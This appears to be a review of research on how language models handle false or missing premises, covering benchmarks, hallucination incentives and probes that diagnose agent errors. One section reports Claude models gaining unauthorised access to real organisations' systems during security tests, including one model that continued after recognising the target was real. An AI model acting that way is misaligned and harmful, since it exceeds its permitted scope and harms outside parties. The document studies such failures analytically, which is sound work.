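In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B abstained most often on the defective competition problems, at 38.5%. But it also abstained on 11.5% of the intact originals, so some of its apparent skill at spotting defects was probably a general tendency to decline. Petrov and colleagues checked for this tendency by recording how many of the original problems each model solved, since a model that rejected every theorem would never "prove" a false one but would fail all the originals.

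Chen and colleagues gave each of eleven models 400 matched pairs of requests, one flawed and one sound. The models objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and 0.55% of the sound ones, or about 24 of 4,400. On this evidence, current models accept flawed requests far too often, and developers have room to make them more critical.

That room is smaller than the low false-alarm rate suggests, because most real requests are presumably sound. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are flawed. At the rates above, the models would correctly object to about 49 of them and wrongly object to about 54 of the 9,900 sound requests, so more than half of all objections would be mistaken. Precision, the share of objections that are justified, depends on how common flawed requests are, so it would be lower in use than on a benchmark with equal numbers of flawed and sound requests.

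PCBench counts an objection only if it identifies the actual flaw, so a model can't score by objecting at random. But it doesn't pair sound versions of its problems with the instruction to check for errors, so the results don't show how often o4-mini would report errors that aren't there.

### Asking, answering conditionally or abstaining

A model that says "I don't know" whenever information is missing avoids making things up, but it isn't much help. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Missing-Premise Benchmark to reward more useful responses. Human experts checked its 274 problems, which contain six kinds of alteration. These include deleting a number, making an exact relationship vague and narrowing a condition so that it no longer covers the case in question.

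One original problem describes a ten-question contest that gives 5 points for a correct answer and takes away 2 for a wrong one. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she has 7 correct answers (35 − 6 = 29). The altered version leaves out the point values. If a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 7, she would have 9 correct answers (36 − 7 = 29). A model that invents point values can therefore produce a consistent solution to a different problem from the one it was given.

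The benchmark sorts responses into five categories. The examples in the table are possible replies to the shopkeeper who forgot to give the delivery time.

| Response | Example | Score | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the fact silently | "You need 140 units." | 0 | −1.0 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming delivery takes a week, 140." | 25 | −0.3 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information to tell." | 50 | 0.3 |
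| Answers conditionally | "You need 20 units for each day of waiting." | 75 | 0.6 |
| Asks | "How long does a delivery take?" | 100 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model tested, at 20.07. A model could score about the same by asking for the missing fact in one problem out of five and inventing it without saying so in the other four. GPT-5 also served as the judge, but human experts agreed with about 98% of its labels on a sample of its own responses. Because every problem in the benchmark is defective, a model that always abstained would score 50, more than twice GPT-5's score. The scores therefore mean little without results on sound problems.

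The last column of the table shows the rewards that Tong and colleagues used to train models to respond better. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They removed a premise from about 30% of the training problems. For comparison, they also trained the same models with two other reward schemes. One rewarded only correct answers, and the other rewarded either solving a problem or writing "I don't know" if it was unanswerable. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

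| Training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85% |
| Rewards for answers or "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02% |
| Rewards for asking, conditioning or abstaining | 51.73 | 91.50% |

The new method beat the "I don't know" training on both measures, but its lead on the benchmark was only three points. That lead needs some caution because the training rewards and the benchmark use the same five categories. The new method also did worse on GSM8K than training only for correct answers. In a smaller experiment, altering half of the training problems instead of 30% raised the benchmark score from 43.79 to 53.19 but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 90.14% to 82.10%. Nobody replies to the model's questions in these tests, so the results don't show whether it would use the missing information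 well.

### Why models answer anyway

One possible cause is that models train mostly on problems that have an answer, so they rarely encounter a question they should object to. Another is that training rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A third is that models go along with whatever the user appears to believe.

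There is good evidence that training on answerable problems with rewards for correct answers makes abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers published after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, then fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. Tong and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-8B, as the table shows, and in the larger Qwen3-14B, whose score dropped from 29.20 to 5.29.

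Their Llama model didn't follow this pattern, and its figure rose slightly from 3.28 to 6.18. This is possibly because the team had already fine-tuned the Qwen models, but not the Llama model, on its own synthetic data before this stage. Llama may have abstained so rarely to begin with that it could hardly abstain less.

These experiments can't separate the effect of the problems from that of the rewards, because the training contained only answerable problems and rewarded only correct answers. Other comparisons suggest that both matter. Tong and colleagues increased the share of defective problems from 10% to 50% without changing the rewards, and the benchmark score rose from 28.28 to 53.19. They also compared two sets of rewards on the same problems. The model rewarded for "I don't know" refused more often, while the other model more often asked a question or gave a conditional answer.

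A model can also learn the habit by imitation, without any rewards. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. It then wrote longer answers to GSM8K questions and abstained less often when a premise was missing.

The evidence for deference is weaker. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier findings from outside mathematics that human feedback can favour persuasive but untruthful responses. Li and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may favour completing the task over criticising it, but they didn't test this. Deference to a false claim can't explain why a model gives a value for ln(a + b), because that question contains no claim. It also doesn't fit well with the finding that models accept a false theorem more readily when it seems to be their own. But the user still asked for a proof in that experiment, so the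 models may have been deferring to the request rather than to the theorem.

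## Assumptions the system makes for itself

Models, like users, can introduce false premises. A model may misremember a fact, fill in a detail the user hasn't given, rely on an outdated observation, or mistake a live system for a test. These premises are harder to catch than a false statement in a request because the model may never state them.

### Recalling a fact wrongly

Suppose the shop's agent recalls that a delivery takes 4 days, instead of looking it up and finding that it takes 14. The shop sells 20 units a day, so the agent calculates that 20 × 4 = 80 units will last until a delivery arrives, and it reorders when 80 are left. The shelf is then empty for ten days. The calculation is valid, but the agent hallucinated the delivery time.

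In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

The paper traces such errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn how they are written without learning which date belongs to which person.

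Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of producing true statements with the task of recognising them. Take an equal mixture of true statements and random falsehoods, and sort them by accepting only those to which the model gives a high enough probability. Then, for any pretrained model,

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could plausibly produce, and δ measures how poorly its probabilities match the training text at the cutoff. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is small, and δ is usually small after pretraining. If the model can't tell a true birthday from a false one, the sorting is little better than guessing, with an error near ½. The formula then gives a rate of false statements near 2 × ½ = 1.

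A related result links errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Neither result makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model can learn to say "I don't know" in later training. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models that apparently had about the same knowledge, since each one's answers matched the reference descriptions in 38.80% of cases. Gemma 2 9B gave false answers in 58.67% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in only 30.00%, because Llama abstained more often.

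Kalai and colleagues count some errors as hallucinations that are not failures of recall. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Because the letters were in the question, V3's error is closer to faulty inference than to a false premise.

### Why guessing pays

Later training can teach a model to abstain, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks, like the training rewards discussed earlier, give no credit for "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so over many questions a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

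A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p > L/(1 + L). The table shows this for four penalties and a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Score for abstaining |
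|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, shows how this can favour the less trustworthy model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost one point, it would score 24 − 75 = −51 per hundred questions, and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4.

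In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This would have caught the three birthdays, but not a wrong date that the model repeats. The safeguard reduced errors but also cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and used a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also helped the other three models.

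The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. The training experiments by Tong and colleagues on Qwen3 are more direct evidence that such scoring encourages guessing. Stating a penalty also doesn't enable a model to estimate accurately which of its answers are right. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

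As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold either. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore applies a penalty of 4 without telling the systems it tests, to measure their default behaviour. Abstaining can also make a system less useful, which these scores can hide. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

### Filling a gap without asking

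Models guess at facts the user asks for, such as a birthday, and sometimes get them wrong. They also guess at the user's requirements, which the user could have supplied in the next message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this hurts performance.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds the facts one message at a time. A model that has been given the hourly rate and the target, but not the melting, can assume that nothing melts and answer three hours.

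GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so a model could get an early answer wrong and still recover. The researchers ran over 200,000 conversations, testing 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and school mathematics, with ten attempts at each instruction in each format.

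Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, and performance fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. Lost information doesn't explain the drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

The models could often still do the tasks, but not dependably. Laban and colleagues compared each model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction with its 10th-percentile score. In the split conversations, the higher score fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the models to choose their words as predictably as possible made them much more consistent on complete instructions but helped little in conversation.

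Laban and colleagues attribute the drop partly to early assumptions. Models proposed full solutions before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on those answers after the missing facts arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long answers, which tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their answers were 33% longer on average.

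A follow-up on four of the tasks gives the clearest evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received only the complete list of shards, but 76.6 when the user restated every shard at the end of a split conversation. Both final messages contained all the information the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. The model's own premature answers are the most likely cause, although the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of a longer text.

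The simulated users are unusual because they never warn the model that more details are coming, and Laban and colleagues concede that giving one fact per message can seem adversarial. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the instruction was split into two parts. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested newer models that look up documents before answering. Performance still generally dropped, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Some systems lost accuracy when the researchers only reworded the question as a series of clues, so the conversation itself was not always the cause.

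An agent can act on a guess before the user sees it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions for running and maintaining software. They tested five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and looked for actions that went beyond the request. Their main finding is that missing details mostly make agents guess rather than fail. If a user asks an agent to delete the old logs, for example, the agent has to decide which logs are old and which machine to delete them from, and it may get this right only by luck.

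### Relying on an old observation

A premise that was true when the agent adopted it can also become false before the agent uses it. Suppose the shop's agent reads that there are 380 units in stock. It needs to reorder when stock falls to 280, which will take five days. Five days later it checks its notes instead of the stockroom, reads 380 again, and waits another five days. By then only 180 units are left. They last nine days but the delivery takes 14, so the shelf is empty for five days.

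How quickly a reading goes out of date depends on the fact being read. The stock figure is wrong by about 20 units after a day, but the shop's address may stay the same for years. Agents also make their own readings out of date, for example when they edit a file but later work from the copy they read before the edit.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) list outdated assumptions about the state of files among the known ways that agents fail. Their own evidence comes from the software around the models. They gathered 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 software projects and analysed a sample of 385 faults by hand. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and dependency drift (21.9%), where outside software that a project relies on has changed.

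Dependency drift resembles the agent's old stock reading, except that the outdated assumption is in the code. The same is true of another pattern in the study, in which requests fail because the software mishandles the expiry of login credentials that were valid when the system obtained them. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix either fault.

The sample probably underrepresents cases where a model acts on old information. It includes only problems that someone noticed, reported and fixed in code, and an agent that orders five days late produces no error message. Shah, Morovati and colleagues note that even ordinary faults can be hard to trace because error handling is weak and logs are sparse. A log of when the agent last checked each fact would make the late order much easier to explain.

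### Mistaking the situation

The most consequential assumption an agent makes may be about what kind of situation it is in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. This happened in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

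The testers therefore supplied one false premise, and the models added another by assuming that whatever they reached must belong to the exercise. This assumption had some basis, because such tests often include realistic details, and Anthropic says that a realistic-looking target would not be clear evidence that the target was real. The three models responded differently when better evidence appeared.

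According to its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" if so. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. The date was correct, but the model took it as proof that someone had staged the systems. Anthropic doesn't explain the error, but the model may have assumed from its training text that the present was earlier than 2026. It never revisited the conclusion, and it interpreted later activity by real outside systems as scripted.

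The third model, an internal research version, also assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. It then noticed that one target had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

A false premise explains each model's behavior differently. Mythos 5 kept its false belief because it drew a bad inference from the evidence. Opus 4.7 had already corrected its belief about the target, so its decision to continue needs another explanation. Anthropic's explanation is that the model assumed the real systems were part of the challenge, although Anthropic's account of the incident mentions this reasoning in only two of the four runs. Google DeepMind uses "mistake" to mean harm that an agent causes unknowingly, which makes the term harder to apply to an agent that knows its target is real.

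Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is the company's own account, and at the time of publication it was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the differences between the models, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The newest model behaved best, but this was in a single run.

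The calculation for when to guess also applies here, with much higher stakes. If attacking a real organisation by mistake is 999 times as bad as completing an exercise is good, going ahead makes sense only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the target is simulated. An unexpected date can't justify that much confidence. Stopping to ask would have taken a few minutes of the testers' time.

### How evaluators expose hidden assumptions

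The simplest method is to withhold a detail and see whether the agent asks for it. *ClarEval* (2026) does this to coding tasks by omitting information, removing a constraint or replacing exact wording with vague wording. In the shop, an evaluator could leave out the delivery time, drop a spending limit, or change "14 days" to "a while". Also running the complete version shows whether the agent could have done the task when given the detail.

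The instructions agents receive matter as much as the information missing from the task. *ClarEval* tells its agents to ask clarifying questions if a task is ambiguous, so it tests how well they ask rather than whether they would think to ask. A similar instruction had a large effect in PCBench, which suggests that an agent's skill at asking can differ greatly from its tendency to ask unprompted. *AM-Bench* (2026) checks whether agents actually asked for clarification by using a model to search the records of their runs.

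An agent that asks questions also has to use the answers. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests nine coding models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 software projects, with a simulated client to answer their questions. The benchmark separately scores how well each agent answers questions about the requirements and whether its software passes the tests. An agent that gets a requirement wrong in both was probably working from a false premise, while one that states the requirement correctly but whose software still fails made the mistake in implementing it.

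Evaluators also have to decide which details an agent needs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels each point in a conversation by whether the user has given enough information yet, which lets evaluators identify premature answers. Eight people checked the labels and found that many supposedly essential details only confirmed what anyone would have assumed by default. The researchers had to correct the labels because the benchmark would otherwise have counted sensible answers as premature.

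An evaluator can test for outdated beliefs by changing the environment during the task. After the agent has read the stock figure, the evaluator removes 100 units, updates the record without telling the agent, and checks whether the next order reflects the new number. The agent must be able to discover the change, or the test measures luck. A second run without any change helps identify an agent that recounts the stockroom before every step, which would pass the first test but waste a lot of time.

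An evaluator can ask the agent to list its assumptions and then compare them with the facts. If the agent writes "delivery takes 4 days, from memory" and the figure is wrong, the evaluator learns both the error and its source. But the agent may leave out an assumption it has never put into words, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice. The question can also prompt the agent to check facts it would otherwise have taken for granted. The evaluator can avoid changing the original run by asking a copy of the agent, paused at the same point.

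## Telling a misread fact from a wrong choice

An agent can list its assumptions only if it can write, and some recent models can't. A System One model receives a description of the situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without producing any text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains that the name comes from the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. TypeSafe AI released its first such model, Jev, in September 2026. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev can't hallucinate. But it can still pick the wrong option, and when it does, there is no explanation to examine.

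In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues distinguish misread facts from wrong choices by comparing the action a model chooses with its answers to separate questions about the facts. The method doesn't use the model's explanations, so it also works on models that write them.

### One situation, several questions

The researchers freeze a situation partway through a task. They give the model the goal, the history of actions and results, any rules that apply, and every action it could take next. In one question, the model chooses the next action. The other questions are probes about facts determined by the environment, such as whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is holding, or whether a rule permits a certain action. The model answers each question without seeing the others, so a probe can't remind it of something it had overlooked.

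Suppose the shop has 100 units left and no delivery on the way, and its agent should reorder at 280. The agent's answers can fall into four cells.

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | Knows the stock and that nothing is coming, and orders | Knows the stock and that nothing is coming, but waits |
| A fact wrong | Thinks 90 units are left, and orders | Thinks a delivery is coming, and waits |

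The bottom-left cell shows that a misread fact doesn't always matter, because an agent with 90 units should also order. The apparent bad choice in the top-right cell may have another cause if the probes left out a fact that the decision depends on.

### When the probes can support a diagnosis

In a hypothetical example, two shops each have 280 units in stock and sell 20 a day, and the probes ask only about those two numbers. The first shop has nothing on order, so it should order more. The second has a delivery due tomorrow, so it should wait. The correct probe answers are the same for both shops, but the right action differs. If a model answers both probes correctly for the first shop and then waits, it may have misread the delivery record, which the probes didn't ask about.

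Li and colleagues turn this into a test of the probes. Take all the situations s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that have the same goal and rules and the same correct probe answers, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The probes are sufficient for that group if

G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅

At least one action must be correct across all the situations the agent could be in, given those answers. The two shops fail this test, but a probe about deliveries fixes the problem by putting them in separate groups.

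Comparing situations two at a time isn't enough. Suppose the agent has to order from supplier A, B or C, and one of them has closed, but no probe checks which. Either of the two open suppliers is a correct choice. Any two of these situations therefore share a correct action (C is correct whether A or B has closed), but no supplier is correct in all three.

An evaluator can run this test without any model. In a small artificial environment, the evaluator can check every situation, but realistic data may always contain a counterexample that the sample missed. Passing the test means that a wrong action after correct answers can't be due to a fact the probes left out, but it doesn't show that a model used the facts it reported.

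### Results for eighteen systems

The main comparison uses 19,663 situations. Almost half come from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as putting a clean knife in a drawer. Most of the rest come from two other simulators (a grid world called BabyAI and a cooking game called TextWorld) and from τ²-bench, a set of airline and retail customer service tasks. The researchers had some of the simulators' scripted players take random actions or issue invalid commands so that the histories would include mistakes and detours.

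They tested seventeen fast systems. Fourteen are System One models and three are ordinary language models with reasoning turned off, scored by the probability they give each option. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering each question and cost about 73 times as much as Jev. The table gives the results for five systems as percentages of all situations.

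| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Jev | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Torchcast-27B | 60.4 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 |

GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in 11.6% of situations. It had every fact right in 9.9% of situations and at least one wrong in the other 1.7%, so about 85% of its wrong choices followed a correct reading. That share was 81% for Gemma, 73% for Jev and 49% for Kev-9B. Li and colleagues conclude that when strong systems choose wrongly, they have mostly read the facts correctly.

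GPT-6.1 had every fact right in 85% of the situations where it chose wrongly, but it also had every fact right in 94.3% of all situations. If misreading had no effect on its choices, the two percentages would be about the same. The first is lower because misreading made wrong choices more likely. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 30% of the situations where it had a fact wrong, and in about 10% of those where it had them all right.

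This also explains much of the reported rise, as accuracy improves, in the share of errors that follow a correct reading, since a system that rarely misreads has few chances to err after misreading. The raw percentages are more informative, and they show that better systems have improved much more at reading than at choosing. Errors after a misread fact fall from 19.0% of situations for Kev-9B to 1.7% for GPT-6.1, while errors after a correct reading fall only from 18.4% to 9.9%.

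Some of the clearest evidence that a system can read the facts correctly and still choose the wrong action comes from customer service. The researchers changed one field in a record so that the policy required a different action. Jev, Gemma and two other fast systems, Clef-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, answered every probe about the changed records correctly. But in 83 matched cases they switched to a different action only 22% to 57% of the time, depending on the system. Jev showed the reverse in a set of 300 coding situations, where it always chose the right action but answered only 85.2% of the probes correctly.

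### When a "wrong" action was right

An action counts as wrong if it isn't in the answer key, so the results are only as accurate as the key. In the three simulators, Li and colleagues checked the key by calculating how many steps each supposedly wrong action added to the shortest remaining route to the goal.

When GPT-6.1 read the facts correctly but was marked wrong for its choice, its action was often just as good as the one in the answer key, which listed only some of the best actions. This was true in 34% of cases in ALFWorld, 64% in BabyAI and 96% in TextWorld. The calculation uses the simulator's full layout, so it may also give credit for lucky choices. An overly strict key affects strong systems most, because they make fewer real errors and a larger share of their recorded errors therefore comes from the key.

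Customer service tasks have no shortest route to compare against. GPT-6.1 scored 70.9% on them, the lowest of the six strongest systems, mainly because it was cautious. When the correct step in the answer key was a database action, usually a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead 16.7% of the time and looked something up again another 5.3% of the time. Together these made up 80% of its errors in those situations. Four of the fast systems wrote back to the customer only 2.8% to 7.0% of the time.

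The key came from successful past runs, so it shows that acting immediately worked but doesn't show that checking first was a mistake. Asking for a second confirmation is a nuisance when someone is changing a seat, but it may be worthwhile before cancelling a family's flights. Caution helped GPT-6.1 when the key's answer was a reply. The model was right in 69.5% of those cases, compared with 34% to 64% for the same four systems.

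Other flaws in the answer key made the systems' reading look worse than it was. In 303 household situations, two pieces of furniture shared a location and the key named the wrong one. The strong systems nearly always named the one in the text, so the researchers had marked correct readings as misreadings. Removing all 398 household situations with this kind of flaw raised the share of Gemma's household errors made after a correct reading from 81.0% to 88.5%.

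The 85% figure for GPT-6.1 therefore isn't the share of its errors that were bad choices, because it also includes good actions that the key left out, defensible caution, and possibly misread facts that no probe covered.

### Situations where the facts settle the action

To rule out missing facts, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations that pass their sufficiency test. In half, a household robot follows a list of house rules, and in the other half a support agent follows a refund policy. The agent must apply the first of four numbered rules whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The history establishes eight facts, sometimes reversing one later. Four of them decide which rule applies, and the other four are distractors that suggest plausible actions outside the rules.

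Suppose an agent's first rule is to replace damaged goods and its second is to refund anything returned within 30 days. If a customer returns a damaged lamp after a week, both rules' conditions are met, but the first rule takes priority, so the agent should replace the lamp. A model that knows the lamp is damaged and was returned after a week, but still gives a refund, has read the facts correctly and applied the rules wrongly.

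Each system made its choice under three conditions: with only the history, with only a list of the facts, and with the history plus its own earlier answers to the probes. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in each condition.

| System | History only | Facts only | History and own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Jev | 79.1 | 100 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 95.5 |
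| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2 | 100 | 93.7 |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1 | 100 | 82.7 |

Jev made 251 errors when working from the history, and in nearly all of these cases it answered correctly when asked about the four deciding facts. In 125 errors it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition also held, as in the lamp example. In 103 it acted on a distractor, and in the other 23 it used the default although a rule applied. So Jev could find the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed when a single question required both.

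Only 26 of GPT-6.1's 86 errors came with all four facts right. In the other 60, or 70%, it had misread at least one, which is nearly the opposite of the headline result. Its own answers didn't help because they contained the same kind of mistake, with 114 wrong values across the 1,200 situations. The rule lists are artificial, so the 70% shouldn't replace the 85% as a general estimate. But when the probes cover everything the decision needs and the answer key has one correct action, the strongest system's main problem is misreading the facts.

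Not all of the fast systems share Jev's weakness either. Gemma chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone, and four System One models scored 95% to 98%.

To find out what was confusing the models, the researchers rewrote the histories without changing the facts that mattered. Simpler wording made almost no difference to Jev. Moving the important events to the end raised its accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and removing the distractors raised it by 8, but only a summary that put the facts together brought it close to 100%. For Clef-27B, removing the distractors alone raised accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4%, so its main problem was acting on facts irrelevant to the rules. The original test would put both models in the same cell.

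The most effective repair was to have ordinary code, instead of the model, choose the action by applying the rules to the model's answers. This gave the right action 99.6% of the time for Jev and 100% for Clef, but it works only where somebody can write the rules down completely, as with a refund policy. Another repair asks Jev again, with its own answers included, only when its confidence in the first choice is below 70%. That reached 93.2% accuracy and needed a second request in 38% of situations. It also depends on the model's confidence being informative. Gemma's confidence would be of little use for this, because it averaged 98% on the main benchmark while Gemma's accuracy was 79%.

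### Supplying facts or the next sub-goal

The same repairs did much less in the original situations. In a sample of 2,783, giving Jev the correct answers to all the probes raised its accuracy from 80.6% to 84.6%. Giving it its own answers raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and showing it only the list of questions raised accuracy by 1.8. Jev either already had these facts or needed different ones.

Li and colleagues then chose 644 household situations and worked out the information a planner needs in each, including where each needed object was, which places the agent had searched, and whether it had already cleaned or heated what it was holding. They also worked out the next sub-goal, such as going to the sink to wash a knife. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of correct information added. The last column gives the share of situations in which the system named the right sub-goal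 when asked separately.

| System | Accuracy alone | Facts added | Sub-goal added | Both added | Names the sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 71.6% | +5.3 | +16.3 | +21.3 | 66.8% |
| Torchcast-27B | 48.6% | +15.5 | +27.5 | +34.6 | 60.1% |
| Clef-27B | 80.6% | +0.9 | +5.9 | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5% | −0.6 | +6.4 | +8.7 | 79.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.3% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 | 35.2% |

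The researchers conclude that Jev's remaining errors in these tasks are planning errors. Its answers to the separate questions partly support this. In 41% of its errors, Jev got the facts right but named the wrong sub-goal. In another 37%, it got both the facts and the sub-goal right but chose an action that didn't pursue the sub-goal, so a better plan alone wouldn't have fixed those errors.

Part of the gain from sub-goals comes from revealing much of the answer, because the researchers derived each sub-goal from the correct actions. Telling a model to wash the knife, for example, rules out most of the options on the list.

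Extra facts can also make choices worse. In some situations, the agent had already seen one of the objects it needed but not another. When the researchers added the correct facts, including a list of places not yet searched, Gemma often went searching instead of fetching the object it had seen. Its accuracy in these situations fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

In an independent study, *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Jev and described it more precisely. They argue that Jev does well when it only has to compare options using the information it is given, and badly when it first has to predict something. They tested it on simple two-player games in which each player chooses one action without knowing the other's choice. In one game, two of Jev's three options were B and C, with these payoffs.

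| Jev's option | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54 | 2 | 83 | 46.3 |
| C | 86 | 85 | 62 | 77.7 |

The full table also gives the opponent's payoffs, and Z gives the opponent the highest payoff whatever Jev does. A rational opponent would therefore play Z, so Jev's best reply is B. Jev gave C, the option with the highest average payoff, a probability of 79%. When told in the prompt that the opponent would play Z, Jev gave B a probability of 96%.

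In 90 games where the best average was a trap like this, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, no better than chance. Yet when asked separately, it predicted the opponent's action correctly 90% of the time. Its choices were no better when that prediction was right (32% correct) than when it was wrong (35%). When Yang and colleagues wrote Jev's own prediction into the prompt and asked again, it chose correctly 94% of the time.

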